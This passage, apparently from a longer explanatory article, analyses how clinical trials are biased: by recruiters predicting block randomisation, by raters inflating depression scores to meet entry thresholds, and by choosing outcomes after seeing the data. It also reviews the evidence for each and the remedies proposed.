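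*b* + (4^*b* / C(2*b*, *b*) − 1) / 2

For *b* = 2 this gives 2 + (16/6 − 1)/2 = 2.83, as before. For blocks of six it gives 3 + (64/20 − 1)/2 = 4.1 correct guesses, or 68%. Doubling the block size from four to eight reduces the success rate only from 71% to 67%.

Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Risk of selection bias in randomised trials*, give a higher figure of 83% for the probability that a recruiter can guess correctly in blocks of four when one treatment is ahead by one patient. This is the average of her chances after the first patient, when she is right 2/3 of the time, and after the third, when she is always right. A recruiter who knows where the block started can do better than rely on the average, because she knows which of her guesses are certain.

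A recruiter can guess better than chance without keeping a log. If she remembers only the last patient's treatment and always guesses the other one, she is right half the time for the first patient in a block of four and 2/3 of the time for the other three, or 62.5% overall.

### How guesses become a false result

Suppose the tablet does nothing, but the recruiter wants it to succeed. When she expects the next treatment to be the tablet, she enrols someone whose outcome will be better than average by an amount *h*, and when she expects the dummy, she enrols someone whose outcome will be *h* worse than average. She might do this by describing the trial more or less encouragingly, or by asking a patient to come back next week.

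Each correct guess shifts the difference between the group totals by *h* in the tablet's favour, because either a better patient takes the tablet or a worse one takes the dummy. Each wrong guess does the opposite. In a block of four she makes 2.83 correct guesses and 1.17 wrong ones on average, a surplus of 1.67. Each treatment has two patients per block, so the difference between the group averages is 1.67*h*/2, or about 0.83*h* (unrelated to the 83% above). Recruiting more patients doesn't reduce this difference, because every block has the same expected bias.

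Suppose *h* is 0.2 standard deviations, or 2 points on a depression scale where scores have a standard deviation of 10. The spurious difference is then 0.83 × 0.2 = 0.167 standard deviations. With 200 patients in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1, so the bias is 1.67 standard errors. The researchers will declare an effect if the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A random error of more than 0.29 standard errors in the same direction as the bias is therefore enough to produce a false positive, which happens about 38% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

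With 800 patients, the false-positive rate rises to about 65%, because the bias is the same but the standard error is smaller. However, the calculation assumes that the recruiter acts on every guess and always finds a suitable patient. If only a quarter of the patients in the trial of 400 came from recruiters who behaved like this, the false-positive rate would be about 7%.

*The impact of selection bias in randomized multi-arm parallel group clinical trials* (Uschner, Hilgers and Heussen, 2018) extends the model to trials with three or more treatments. It models each patient's outcome as the treatment's average, plus η*b*, plus random variation. η is the strength of the selection, and *b* is 1 if the recruiter wants a patient with a better prognosis, −1 if she wants one with a worse prognosis and 0 if she has no preference. She may favour one treatment or several. For example, in a trial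 comparing two doses of a drug with a placebo, she might look for a healthier patient whenever either dose has fallen behind in the number of patients assigned to it.

Uschner and colleagues then generated 10,000 allocation lists for each design and calculated the false-positive rate for each list. With three treatments, 32 patients on each and blocks of three, every list had a rate above 5%. When one block covered the whole trial, 76% of the lists did. These percentages count a list with a rate of 5.1% the same as one with a rate of 25%. When they cut the strength of the selection to a quarter, the false-positive rates fell, but the percentages of lists above 5% hardly changed.

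A statistician who suspects selection bias can add the recruiter's guesses to the analysis as an extra variable. In a simulated trial of 48 patients, this correction removed the bias with little loss of power when the blocks were large. In blocks of three, the guesses and the treatments coincided so often that their effects were hard to separate, and the power fell from the planned 80% to about 66%. The correction also depends on knowing which treatment the recruiter favoured and how she guessed.

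### What recruiters do

Between 1988 and 1995, Kenneth Schulz, a specialist in trial methods, asked at least 400 participants in more than 20 workshops about their experiences. About half could recall a case in which someone had worked out the allocation sequence. According to Paludan-Müller and colleagues, the methods included holding envelopes up to the light, comparing their weights and finding the list in the chief investigator's office. These were informal conversations in front of colleagues, and several people may have described the same case, so the accounts show that people worked out allocation sequences but not how often they did so.

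Two surveys asked recruiters specifically about guessing. In 2005 Brown and colleagues reported that 4 of 25 clinicians and research nurses admitted keeping a log of past allocations to try to predict future ones. Later papers often cite this as 16% of investigators without mentioning that it was four people. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 36%.

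Bruce, Ndungu and colleagues surveyed hospital staff in Britain for *Predictability and Subversion in Randomised Controlled trials*. In their interim results, 32 of 72 respondents (44%) had tried to guess the next allocation. Only 3% thought they could predict it, and another 33% said they might, depending on what information they had. When asked what they would use, respondents most often named the previous allocation, which would be enough for the 62.5% success rate above. These figures are provisional, because the researchers wanted 196 responses and the Nottingham Clinical Trials Unit has since published the full survey. Some respondents may also have guessed out of curiosity, without acting on the guess.

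Direct evidence that recruiters act on their knowledge of the next treatment is rare. *Subversion of allocation concealment in a randomised controlled trial* (Kennedy, Torgerson and colleagues, 2017) reports the clearest case. In the mid-1990s, 28 clinicians in Britain and Ireland recruited 654 patients to a trial of hernia surgery. For the first half of the trial, they opened numbered envelopes to find out each patient's treatment. The median age was 59 in the group that got the new operation and 63 in the control group, a gap that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. The gap was far larger for three of the clinicians, whose patients had median ages of 57 against 72, 33 against 69, and 47 against 72. One surgeon's records showed that he had skipped some envelopes and used others out of order.

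The organisers then switched to a central telephone service, and the age gap disappeared. This comparison is not conclusive, because the new system also balanced the groups by age band, which would have kept their ages similar even if a clinician had been choosing patients. One of the three clinicians also recruited only four patients after the change. But the records from the first half are hard to explain innocently, and the organisers left the three clinicians' patients out of the final analysis.

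Kennedy and colleagues blame the envelopes and don't think anyone guessed. A central telephone service prevents people from opening envelopes or holding them up to the light, but it doesn't prevent them from guessing the next treatment. Kennedy and colleagues mention another trial in which someone subverted the allocation despite such a service, probably because the blocks were predictable.

Kahan and colleagues say that a recruiter may be able to guess allocations even when concealment is adequate. Berger (2016) replies in *Risk of selection bias in randomized trials* that an allocation someone can predict is not concealed. Berger's use of the term is better for readers of trial reports, who may otherwise take "adequate concealment" to mean that nobody could have predicted the next treatment.

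In many trials, recruiters may be able to guess the next treatment. Kahan and colleagues examined 152 trials that were not fully blind, published in four leading medical journals in 2010. Only 4 used simple randomisation, and 53 didn't report their method. In 67 trials, the researchers balanced the treatments separately at each site, so a recruiter could keep count by tracking only her own patients. Of these, 39 also used permuted blocks, and this combination is the easiest to guess. Nobody knows how many recruiters took advantage of these opportunities.

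Another approach is to compare the results of trials that concealed their allocations well with those of trials that didn't. In 1995 Schulz and colleagues reported that inadequate concealment exaggerated treatment effects, measured as odds ratios, by 41% on average. In a 2012 overview that combined seven such studies, the average exaggeration was 7% for trials with unclear or inadequate concealment, and larger where the outcome was a matter of judgement. Trials with poor concealment may also have other faults, so poor concealment may not account for all of even the 7%.

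### Good intentions, and bias in both directions

An average exaggeration of 7% could also hide larger biases that partly cancel out. If half the trials overstated the benefit by 10 points and the other half understated it by 10, the average would show no bias.

Paludan-Müller and colleagues looked for research on why people decipher allocations and found only three studies, including the workshops and the survey of 25 recruiters. The third was a web survey of people involved in trials, in which about 30 respondents described particular cases. They often said that the aim was to give patients in greater need the treatment that the recruiter thought was better. Another major reason was to show that a treatment worked. Some of the 25 recruiters had hoped for an allocation that would make travel easier for a patient, and a surgeon in one of the workshop stories wanted to practise a particular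 operation.

These motives can push the result in opposite directions. A recruiter who wants to prove that a drug works will give it to patients who are likely to recover. If she already believes that it works, she may save it for the sickest, which will make it look worse than it is. Paludan-Müller and colleagues propose that the direction depends on the combination of the recruiter's motive and the treatment she prefers, but even this may not be enough to predict it. In the hernia trial, the new operation probably required a longer anaesthetic, so a surgeon worried about frail patients would have kept them out of the new group. That surgeon would also have been acting out of concern for patients, but the new operation would have looked better.

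Researchers have tended to overlook that this bias can either exaggerate or understate a treatment's effect. Of 57 publications on trial methods that commented on the bias, 16 mentioned only exaggeration, 11 noted that it could go either way, and the rest didn't discuss its direction. A sceptic who always marks down the results of trials with poorly concealed allocation will therefore sometimes correct in the wrong direction.

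### Detecting it afterwards

Kennedy and colleagues discovered the problem by comparing the ages of the two groups. Statisticians usually advise against testing for such differences, because in a properly randomised trial any difference must be due to chance. Vance Berger, a statistician who has collected more than 30 suspected cases of subversion, replies that the test is a way to find out whether the trial was properly randomised.

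Berger and Derek Exner devised a more specific test. In a trial with blocks of four, some of the patients on the tablet joined when the recruiter could be certain that the tablet was next, and others joined when equal numbers in the block had been assigned to each treatment. The two groups should do equally well on average if she wasn't choosing patients, so if the first group did better, she may have been. The test can detect selection by characteristics nobody recorded, such as a doctor's impression that a patient looked frail. Berger wants researchers to run it in every trial, partly to deter such selection.

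A recent dispute about stroke treatment shows that suspicions about randomisation are easier to raise than to confirm. Guidelines recommend alteplase, a drug that dissolves clots, within 4.5 hours of certain strokes. In *A methodological assessment of randomization integrity in alteplase for acute ischemic stroke* (2025), Garg, Torrealba-Acosta and colleagues, including Berger, argue that two of the trials behind this advice, NINDS and ECASS-3, were probably not properly randomised.

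Their main method is to combine the trials as if the baseline characteristics were outcomes. Alteplase can't change how old patients were when they joined, so the age gaps between the groups should vary from trial to trial only by chance. The usual measure of variation beyond chance, I², should then be zero. They found 15% for age, 45% for weight and 31% for stroke severity. I² fell to zero for age and weight when they removed NINDS, and for stroke severity when they removed ECASS-3.

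This is weak evidence. All three confidence intervals for I² included zero, and chance alone will produce an estimate above zero in about 40% of sets of five or six trials without gaming. Removing the most extreme trial also tends to lower the estimate, whatever made that trial extreme. The age and weight gaps in NINDS and the severity gap in ECASS-3 were each statistically significant, while about 16 comparisons should produce only about one such gap by chance. That is suggestive, but age and weight are related, so the two gaps in NINDS are not independent.

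How the researchers ran NINDS is more troubling. They attached sealed envelopes containing the allocations to the drug packs, for use in emergencies. By the end of the trial, 16 envelopes had been opened, 8 of them with no recorded safety reason. The researchers randomised patients within subgroups and planned equal numbers on each treatment, but in most subgroups the numbers were unequal. Staff may also have been able to tell which patients were on alteplase, because it can cause bleeding and froths when mixed. These problems made subversion possible, but they don't show that anyone chose a patient because of the next allocation.

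Garg and colleagues also estimate how much the two trials affect the overall result. With all the trials included, alteplase increased the share of patients with a good outcome by 3 percentage points (confidence interval −1 to 8). Without NINDS and ECASS-3, the increase was 1 point (−4 to 6). They attribute the 2-point difference to selection bias, but removing two trials with favourable results would lower the average even if both were sound, and the two intervals largely overlap. Other researchers have reanalysed the trials, adjusting for the recorded imbalances. Garg and colleagues respond, correctly, that this can't correct for unrecorded differences, but they don't establish that there were any.

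### Balance against predictability

With simple randomisation, earlier allocations don't help anyone guess the next one. If 15 of the first 20 patients got the tablet, the 21st is still equally likely to get either treatment. Kahan and colleagues recommend using simple randomisation much more, because unequal groups lose little information unless the trial is small. With 400 patients, only about 1 trial in 20 will have a split at least as uneven as 220 to 180, and a trial with that split gives as much information as an evenly split trial of 396. With 20 patients, about 1 trial in 9 will have a split of 14 to 6 or worse, and a 14 to 6 split gives only as much information as an evenly split trial of about 17.

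Besides differing in size, small groups can easily differ in age or severity. McPherson, Campbell and Elbourne (2012), in *Use of randomisation in clinical trials*, cite advice to use simple randomisation only in trials of more than about 200 patients. Some of the British trial specialists they surveyed thought it unsuitable only for trials of fewer than 50 patients, and others for anything below 1,000. Several also valued balance because it makes the results look more credible.

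Berger adds the problem of *chronological bias*. If one group happens to get more of the early patients and care improves during the trial, the other group will look better for reasons unrelated to the treatment. He also claims that nobody really uses simple randomisation, since any researcher whose list assigned every patient to the same treatment would throw it away and draw another. This objection is weak for large trials, because with 400 patients the chance of a split more uneven than 60:40 is less than 1 in 10,000, but it has more force in a trial of 20.

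Berger prefers to limit the imbalance and otherwise leave the allocation to chance. In the version called the *big stick*, the researchers toss a coin for each patient until one treatment is ahead by, say, three, and then give the next patient the other treatment. A recruiter who keeps count can be certain of the next treatment only when the gap has reached the limit. Blocks of six also keep the gap to three or less, but they make the next treatment much easier to guess. The table applies the earlier calculation to several methods, with 400 patients and *h* = 0.2 standard deviations.

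| Method | Correct guesses | Spurious difference | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks of two | 75% | 1.00*h* | 52% |
| Blocks of four | 71% | 0.83*h* | 38% |
| Blocks of six | 68% | 0.73*h* | 31% |
| Big stick, limit of three | 58% | 0.33*h* | 10% |
| One block of 400 | 53% | 0.12*h* | 6% |
| Simple randomisation | 50% | 0 | 5% |

Many researchers believe they can keep permuted blocks and solve the problem by varying the block size at random. McPherson and colleagues say this "eliminates the problem of predictability". Uschner and colleagues say it has no benefit in the Blackwell and Hodges model, and Kahan and colleagues say it helps, but not enough.

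The recruiter's strategy explains much of the disagreement. If she always guesses the treatment that has been assigned less often so far, she can keep a running count without knowing where any block starts, because every block assigns the two treatments equally often. When blocks of four and six are equally common, she expects 2.83 correct guesses per block of four and 4.1 per block of six. That is 6.93 in every 10, or 69%, which is between the rates for the two sizes. With an equal mix of blocks of two and four, she is right 72% of the time, more often than with blocks of four alone.

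Random block sizes remove much of the recruiter's certainty. Suppose the first three patients at her site got the tablet, the tablet and the dummy. In a fixed block of four, she knows that the dummy is next. If the block was equally likely to be a four or a six, the probability that the dummy is next is about 84%. Varying the sizes therefore hinders a recruiter who acts only when she is sure, but does little to stop one who acts on a probable guess. Garg and colleagues cite a review of 179 open trials that found that the age gaps between groups varied more than chance should produce, both in trials with fixed blocks of four and in trials with varied blocks that included blocks of two.

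Another option is to stop balancing the treatments within each site. A recruiter can then infer much less from her own count, because the next allocation also depends on patients elsewhere. Kahan and colleagues argue that researchers can allow for differences between sites in the analysis. Berger disagrees and would keep the balance within sites but replace the blocks. Kahan and colleagues have the better argument on guessing, since a statistician can adjust for the site where a patient joined but not for a recruiter's unrecorded reasons for choosing that patient.

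*Minimisation* is the main alternative to blocks. A computer assigns each new patient the treatment that would leave the groups most alike in characteristics such as age, sex and site. Without a random element, anyone with the same information could predict every allocation except ties. Researchers can reduce this risk by assigning the treatment that best balances the groups with a probability of, say, 80%. In the survey by McPherson and colleagues, 17 respondents always used minimisation without a random element and only one always included one.

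The random element in minimisation provides only limited protection against guessing. If a single-site trial balanced only the number of patients on each treatment, and had an 80% chance of assigning the treatment with fewer, a recruiter who always guessed that treatment would be right about 69% of the time, much as with blocks of six. Minimisation is harder to guess in large trials mainly because the recruiter doesn't know the details of patients at other sites.

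Researchers can also make a correct guess less useful. If they balance the treatments separately within each age group and stage of disease, a recruiter who expects the tablet has to find someone unusually healthy for that age and stage. In the model above, this reduces *h* and leaves the number of correct guesses unchanged. Kahan and colleagues recommend adding this balancing to a less predictable method.

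They also suggest having someone who doesn't know the earlier allocations recruit the patients, even if everyone else in the trial does. This recruiter can't use earlier allocations to guess the next one, so the researchers can balance the groups however they like. The recruiter must have no other part in the patients' care, and the method works only as long as nobody tells the recruiter which treatments earlier patients received. Only 2 of the 152 trials in the review reported doing this.

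## Inflated scores at a known entry threshold

A recruiter who can't guess the next treatment can still let in patients who don't qualify. Many antidepressant trials require a minimum score on the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), on which a rater scores each of ten symptoms from 0 to 6, for a maximum of 60. If the threshold is 26 and a patient's symptoms seem to merit a 24, a rater who knows the threshold can get the patient into the trial by adding one point for poor sleep and one for poor appetite.

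The rater often has a reason to give the patient those points. The sponsor may pay the clinic for each patient enrolled and press it to enrol quickly. The patient may also know the threshold, and may want the treatment or the payment for taking part. A rater who feels sorry for a patient may also choose the higher score when unsure, without noticing.

The trial then uses the same scale to measure improvement. Once the patient is enrolled, nobody has a reason to add points, so the next score can drop back to 24 even if the treatment did nothing. Papakostas, Østergaard and Iovieno (2015), in *The Nature of Placebo Response in Clinical Studies of Major Depressive Disorder*, call this drop a "pseudoimprovement".

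### The cost to the trial

Raters inflate these scores before anyone knows which treatment the patient will get, so inflation affects both groups alike. If they add 3 points to every first score, both groups appear to improve by 3 extra points and the difference between them stays the same. In a study without a comparison group, all 3 points would look like an effect of the drug. Inflation may not cancel out if the researchers count *responders*, usually patients whose score falls by at least half. A patient who goes from 26 to 14 has improved by 46% and isn't a responder. If the rater recorded the 26 as 29, the improvement becomes 52% and the patient counts as a responder, whether on the drug or placebo.

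Most of the damage comes from admitting people who are too mildly ill to benefit. Suppose the drug beats placebo by 3 points in patients who truly qualify and has no advantage in the rest. If 30% of the patients enrolled don't qualify, the average effect falls to 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points. The number of patients a trial needs is proportional to the inverse square of the effect, so it grows by a factor of (3/2.1)², or about 2. If scores have a standard deviation of 10, a trial needs about 350 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect, and about 710 for the same chance of detecting a 2.1-point effect. A sponsor who recruits 350 without knowing about the inflation has only a 50% chance of detecting the drug's effect.

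The assumption that patients with milder symptoms benefit less has some support. Papakostas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 182 trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which the drugs' advantage over placebo grew with severity, mainly because severely ill patients responded less to placebo. A higher entry threshold should therefore make a trial more likely to succeed. But in another analysis they cite, covering 51 trials, the patients' average starting score predicted success and the threshold didn't. The usual explanation is that raters inflate scores to meet whatever threshold the sponsor sets. This is plausible but incomplete, because inflation would also distort the average starting score, which still predicted success.

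In the previous section, a recruiter who steered patients could make a useless drug look effective. Inflated entry scores benefit the clinic and hurt the sponsor, which may be why much of the research on them comes from companies that sponsors pay to train and check raters.

### Comparing trials with different entry rules

In a conference abstract, *Comparing Baseline MADRS Distributions by Inclusionary Scale Use in Major Depression Studies*, Kott and colleagues (2026) analysed 7,034 starting scores from 20 trials. Patients averaged 34.3 on the MADRS in the 14 trials that used it to decide who could enter, and 31.0 in the 6 that used the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale instead. After converting the Hamilton thresholds to MADRS equivalents to account for some trials being stricter than others, the researchers still found a difference of 2.6 points, which they attribute to raters raising borderline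 patients' scores to meet the threshold.

Some of that difference would appear even if every rater were honest. As with the exam marks, a trial that selects on the MADRS tends to admit people whose MADRS scores happened to be high that day. Selecting on the Hamilton scale does this much less. Suppose that applicants average 28 on the MADRS with a standard deviation of 7, that the threshold is also 28, and that the two scales correlate at 0.8. Patients selected on the MADRS would average 33.6 on it, and patients selected at the equivalent Hamilton score would average 32.5, a gap of 1.1 points without any inflation. The correlation is an assumption, and a lower one would explain more of the 2.6-point difference.

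Kott and colleagues acknowledge that they had no matching analysis of whether Hamilton scores are higher when entry depends on the Hamilton scale. Such an analysis would be useful, but it would have the same weakness.

In *How do threshold MADRS eligibility criteria influence MADRS scoring?*, Roy, Iraheta and colleagues (2023) examined three trials that applied a MADRS threshold at different points. Patients had a screening visit and then a baseline visit, which provided the starting score for measuring improvement. The table's last column gives the share of mild cases, meaning patients with fewer than four symptoms of at least moderate severity.

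| Threshold applied at | Number | Screening score | Baseline score | Mild cases, screening to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both visits | 5,052 | 31.6 | 31.7 | 22.5% to 21.2% |
| Screening only | 273 | 34.1 | 32.9 | 10.2% to 16.8% |
| Neither visit | 1,500 | 32.2 | 32.4 | 22.6% to 20.6% |

Scores fell noticeably, by 1.24 points, only in the trial with a threshold at screening alone. The abstract concludes that the share of mild cases in that trial decreased, but this must be a slip, because the figures show a rise and the argument depends on one. The researchers interpret the fall in scores as a sign that some raters or patients reported the severity required for entry and stopped when it no longer affected entry. In the trial with a threshold at both visits, anyone doing this would have had to keep the scores up until baseline, so any fall would have come later.

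*Regression to the mean* predicts the same pattern. People's symptoms vary from week to week, and a threshold at screening selects those who were having a bad week. Some of them will be better by the baseline visit. A second threshold keeps the average up by removing patients who improved too much. A trial without a MADRS threshold hasn't selected for bad weeks on that scale. If everyone screened averaged 28, and scores correlated at 0.8 from one visit to the next, an average of 34.1 among the selected patients would fall by 0.2 × 6.1, or 1.2 points, which is almost exactly the fall that Roy and colleagues found.

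There was only one trial of each type, so any other difference between the trials could also explain the result. If thresholds inflate scores, the trial with two thresholds might also be expected to have higher scores than the trial with none, but its scores were slightly lower.

Signant Health, which sells rating services to drug trials, employs everyone who wrote the 2023 abstract and four of the six people who wrote the 2026 one. The company has something to gain if sponsors worry about inflated scores, though that doesn't make the figures wrong.

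### Scoring the same patients twice

A better approach is to have someone with no stake in enrolment score the same patients. *Site versus centralized raters in a clinical depression trial* (Kobak, Leuchter and colleagues, 2010) describes a trial that did this at two centres and required more than 17 points on the Hamilton scale for entry. A rater at the clinic and a remote rater on a video link each interviewed every patient at the start, after a week and at the end, without seeing the other's scores. Of the patients the clinics scored above 17 at the start, the remote raters scored 35% below 17. By the end, the two sets of scores no longer differed significantly, so patients on placebo improved by 7.5 points according to the clinics but by only 3.2 according to the remote raters.

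Inflation would produce this pattern, but so could honest error, because the comparison included only patients the clinics had admitted. All of them had clinic scores above 17, so a second, equally honest rater would have scored some of them lower. To separate inflation from honest error, the remote raters would need to score everyone who came for screening, including the people turned away, so that honest errors would roughly cancel out. The clinics' scores were still higher a week after the start, which counts against pure chance, since a chance high reading at the start should no longer have mattered. But the clinics' raters may simply have scored generously all the time, regardless of the threshold. Kobak worked for MedAvante, a company that supplied remote raters.

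The gap was much smaller when both raters scored the same conversation. Targum and Catania (2019), in *Audio-digital recordings for surveillance in clinical trials of major depressive disorder*, compared 3,736 pairs of MADRS scores from five trials. Remote raters listened to recordings without knowing which visit or clinic they came from. The clinics' raters scored 0.96 points higher at screening, 0.22 higher at baseline and 0.20 lower at the end. This design can't detect a patient who exaggerates or a rater who asks leading questions, because the remote rater hears the same conversation. The clinics' raters also knew that someone might check their scores, which may have restrained them. Both authors worked for a company that sells this kind of checking.

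Targum and Catania doubt that the screening gap was mainly inflation, because the clinics' raters scored severely ill patients higher than the remote raters did at every visit. Clinic scores of 40 or more averaged 2.75 points above the remote scores, while those between 10 and 19 averaged 0.84 points below. Targum and Catania suggest that a live interview may convey something that a recording doesn't. But they sorted the patients by the clinic's score, which would produce this pattern from random error alone.

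Raters may also score too high when they have nothing to gain. In the pilot study *Voice-Enabled Virtual Patients for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment*, clinicians interviewed simulated patients whose symptoms had preset scores. On average, they rated each symptom about half a point above its preset score, which would add up to roughly 5 points over the ten symptoms, although no patients were being enrolled. The preset scores may not have matched how ill the patients sounded.

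Depression scores also fall substantially when patients fill in the questionnaire themselves. *Minimal clinically important difference on the Beck Depression Inventory* examined three trials of this kind. Patients who said they felt "the same" had still improved by 6.4 points in two of the trials and 4.4 in the third. The paper suggests regression to the mean as an explanation, since trials tend to recruit people with high scores. No rater could have inflated these scores, though the patients could have exaggerated their symptoms at the start.

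The clearest way to separate inflation from regression to the mean is to vary who can predict which measurement will count. Many antidepressant trials begin with a *placebo lead-in*, often lasting a week, in which every patient takes a dummy pill. The staff usually know when it ends, and therefore which visit will supply the starting score. *The double-blind variable placebo lead-in period* (Faries and colleagues, 2001) describes two trials that hid the length of the lead-in from both patients and staff, so the staff could not predict which visit that would be. About 28% of the patients in these trials improved enough during the lead-in to count as placebo responders, compared with fewer than 10% in two trials from around the same time in which only the patients were blind.

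A gap that large is hard to explain by regression to the mean, which should happen whether or not the staff know the schedule. However, these were separate trials, and a longer lead-in would also have given patients more time to improve. An experiment that told a random subset of raters the threshold would give a clearer answer.

An easier check is to look for an excess of scores just above the threshold. MedAvante-ProPhase (2018) describes a version for a trial that required at least 11 points on another depression scale. The analysts calculated each clinic's share of scores between 11 and 13 and compared the clinics' scores with independent telephone ratings. A high share can mean only that a clinic sees many mildly ill people. A sudden drop in the number of scores just below 11 would be stronger evidence of inflation, because regression to the mean doesn't produce one.

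### Participants who learn the criteria

Holly Fernandez Lynch, a specialist in research ethics, and her colleagues ran a kind of experiment with participants that none of these studies ran with raters. Their survey of American adults, described in *Payment, Lying, and Research Eligibility* (Fernandez Lynch, 2019), randomly assigned people to one of seven groups. People in the control group could take part if they had ever had a vaccine. Nearly everyone has, so they had no reason to lie when asked about a recent flu jab. Three groups learned that they would qualify for a payment of $5, $10 or $20 only if they had recently had a flu jab. The other three learned that they would qualify only if they hadn't.

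If everyone had told the truth, all seven groups would have reported about the same vaccination rate, but the rates differed. The share who misreported was between 10.5% and 22.8%, according to Penn Medicine's news release. Larger payments didn't lead to more lying. Regression to the mean can't explain the result, because the researchers changed only the eligibility rule and the payment.

How far this applies to depression trials is uncertain. Exaggerating symptoms throughout an interview with a trained rater is harder than lying about a flu jab with one click in a survey. But the rater has no blood test for hopelessness, and a patient desperate for treatment may have a stronger motive to exaggerate than a survey respondent offered $20 has to lie.

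### Remedies

The experiment suggests asking about symptoms before telling people which answers qualify. A sponsor can likewise hide the threshold from the raters and have someone elsewhere decide who enters the trial. The nearest evidence for this comes from Faries and colleagues, who hid the timing of the lead-in instead of the threshold. When they excluded lead-in responders from the main analysis, the difference between drug and placebo grew in one trial and didn't change in the other. In a meta-analysis by Scott and colleagues, reported by HMP Global Learning Network, ordinary lead-ins, whose timing the staff know, reduced the improvement in both groups and left the difference between them unchanged.

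A threshold is also hard to keep secret. Zu Eulenburg, Kott and colleagues used a commercial database to compile the entry thresholds of recent depression trials in *Choosing the Appropriate Rating Scale for Patient Inclusion and Primary Endpoint Definition*, and a rater might be able to look them up too. Even without a database, a rater who sees which patients are admitted could soon work out the approximate threshold.

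Another common proposal is to use one scale for entry and a different one for the outcome, as about a third of the 110 trials in that analysis did. Among the 58 trials that reported whether they had succeeded, 20 of the 38 that used the same scale succeeded (53%), as did 9 of the 20 that used different scales (45%). With so few trials, the true difference could be anything from about 35 percentage points in favour of one scale to about 19 in favour of two. The analysis found no benefit from using different scales, which the 2026 abstract recommends. Its authors again work for or advise Signant Health and a second company, HMNC.

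The proposal is also weak in principle, because a rater can still inflate the entry scale and let in someone who is too mildly ill. A separate outcome scale may give more accurate starting scores, but errors in those scores mostly cancel out, whereas enrolling people who are too mildly ill reduces the trial's power.

Remote raters deal with both problems, at least when the rater is the cause. *The use of videoconferencing with patients with psychosis* estimates that 8 to 10 remote raters could replace the 60 to 75 raters in a trial with 30 sites, and the smaller group is easier to train to a common standard. It is much less clear whether remote raters help trials detect effective drugs. Kobak and colleagues found less improvement on placebo with remote raters, but improvement on a drug might have shrunk just as much.

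*Magnitude of change with antidepressants and placebo in antidepressant clinical trials* (Khan, Faucett and Brown, 2014) summarises two less encouraging cases. In one, remote raters decided who could enter and also measured the outcome, and the antidepressant escitalopram still failed to beat placebo significantly. In the other, which tested a drug combination, the clinic raters' scores showed a significant benefit (p = 0.030) and the remote raters' scores didn't (p = 0.124). Neither case proves much, since trials of effective antidepressants often fail, and two p-values this far apart can easily come from the same underlying effect.

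Khan and colleagues also compared four trials at their own research centre. In two of them, outside monitors reviewed recordings of the interviews, although the clinic's raters still gave the scores. Patients on placebo improved by 11.5 points in those trials and by 5.4 in the two without recordings, while patients on the drugs improved by about 13.5 points in both pairs. The monitoring may not have caused the larger placebo improvement, because the monitored trials also required a MADRS score of at least 30, compared with 26 in the others. A higher threshold gives raters more reason to inflate scores and selects more strongly for patients who are having a bad week. The four trials also had only 59 patients on placebo in total.

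Papakostas and colleagues point out that using remote raters does not stop patients from exaggerating. A patient who has learned what the trial requires can describe the same symptoms to a remote rater.

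## Choosing outcomes and analyses after seeing the data

An analyst can game a trial after seeing the results, whereas recruiters who steer patients and raters who inflate entry scores have to act before anyone knows them. If the trial measured many outcomes, the analyst can search for one with a p-value below 0.05 and present it as the trial's main outcome. *Big little lies*, which catalogues and simulates such methods, defines *p-hacking* broadly as anything a researcher does to turn a non-significant p-value into a significant one. It adds that researchers are often not fully aware of the consequences.

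### The best of ten outcomes

Suppose the depression tablet does nothing and the researchers measure ten independent outcomes. Each has a 95% chance of being non-significant, so the chance that none is significant is 0.95^10, or 60%. That leaves a 40% chance of at least one significant result. For *k* outcomes, this chance is 1 − 0.95^*k*, which is 23% for 5 outcomes and 64% for 20.

These figures include results that make the tablet look harmful. Each outcome has only a 2.5% chance of significantly favouring a useless tablet, so a sponsor has a 22% chance of finding at least one favourable result among 10 outcomes and a 40% chance among 20.

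Outcomes in a real trial are usually correlated. For example, a patient whose mood improves will often sleep better too. This correlation lowers the chance of a false success. If the ten outcomes were perfectly correlated, they would amount to one outcome measured ten times, and the chance would be 5%. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the chance would be about 29%, and at 0.8 it would be about 17%.

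Flexible analysis raises the chance of a false positive because every new way of analysing an outcome is another test. *The psychology of experimental psychologists* describes how researchers can, for example, drop outliers, invent a new scoring method, combine several measures into one, or divide the sample by age or sex. If researchers test five independent outcomes in all the patients, the chance of at least one false positive is 23%. Testing each outcome again in men alone and in women alone raises it to about 46%, assuming equal numbers of men and women.

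A statistician can correct for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. Ten independent outcomes with a threshold of 0.005 each have a combined false-positive rate of 4.9%. But the correction depends on knowing how many tests the researchers ran, and a paper that reports only the successful one doesn't reveal that. (A machine-learning developer who reports the best of many model variants has the same advantage.)

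### Naming the outcome first

The usual remedy is to have researchers enter the main outcome in a public registry before the first patient joins, when they can't yet know which choice would succeed. The registry dates the entry and keeps every later version. *Outcome switching in cohort studies of interventions* counts an entry as complete if it gives the variable, how it is expressed for each patient, the statistic that summarises each group, and the time point. For the tablet, these might be the depression score, its change since the start of treatment, the group average, and week eight.

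The researchers then write an analysis plan before they know who is taking which treatment. It sets out which patients to include, how to handle those who drop out, which characteristics to adjust for and which test to run. Someone reveals the allocations only after the plan is written. The statisticians run the planned analysis and report it whatever the result. They can also report other analyses if they label them as unplanned. Finally, an editor or a reader compares the paper with the registry entry and the plan.

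Researchers had little reason to register their trials until journals and governments required it. Since 2005, member journals of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors have had a policy of not considering unregistered trials. The United States and several other jurisdictions require registration by law.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

If researchers used to choose their outcomes after seeing the data, they should have reported fewer successes once they had to register their trials. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers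 had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

Twelve of the later trials also found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to call that measure the main outcome, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have claimed success, depending on whether the 12 include the two that succeeded on their actual main outcome. This is close to the success rate of the earlier trials.

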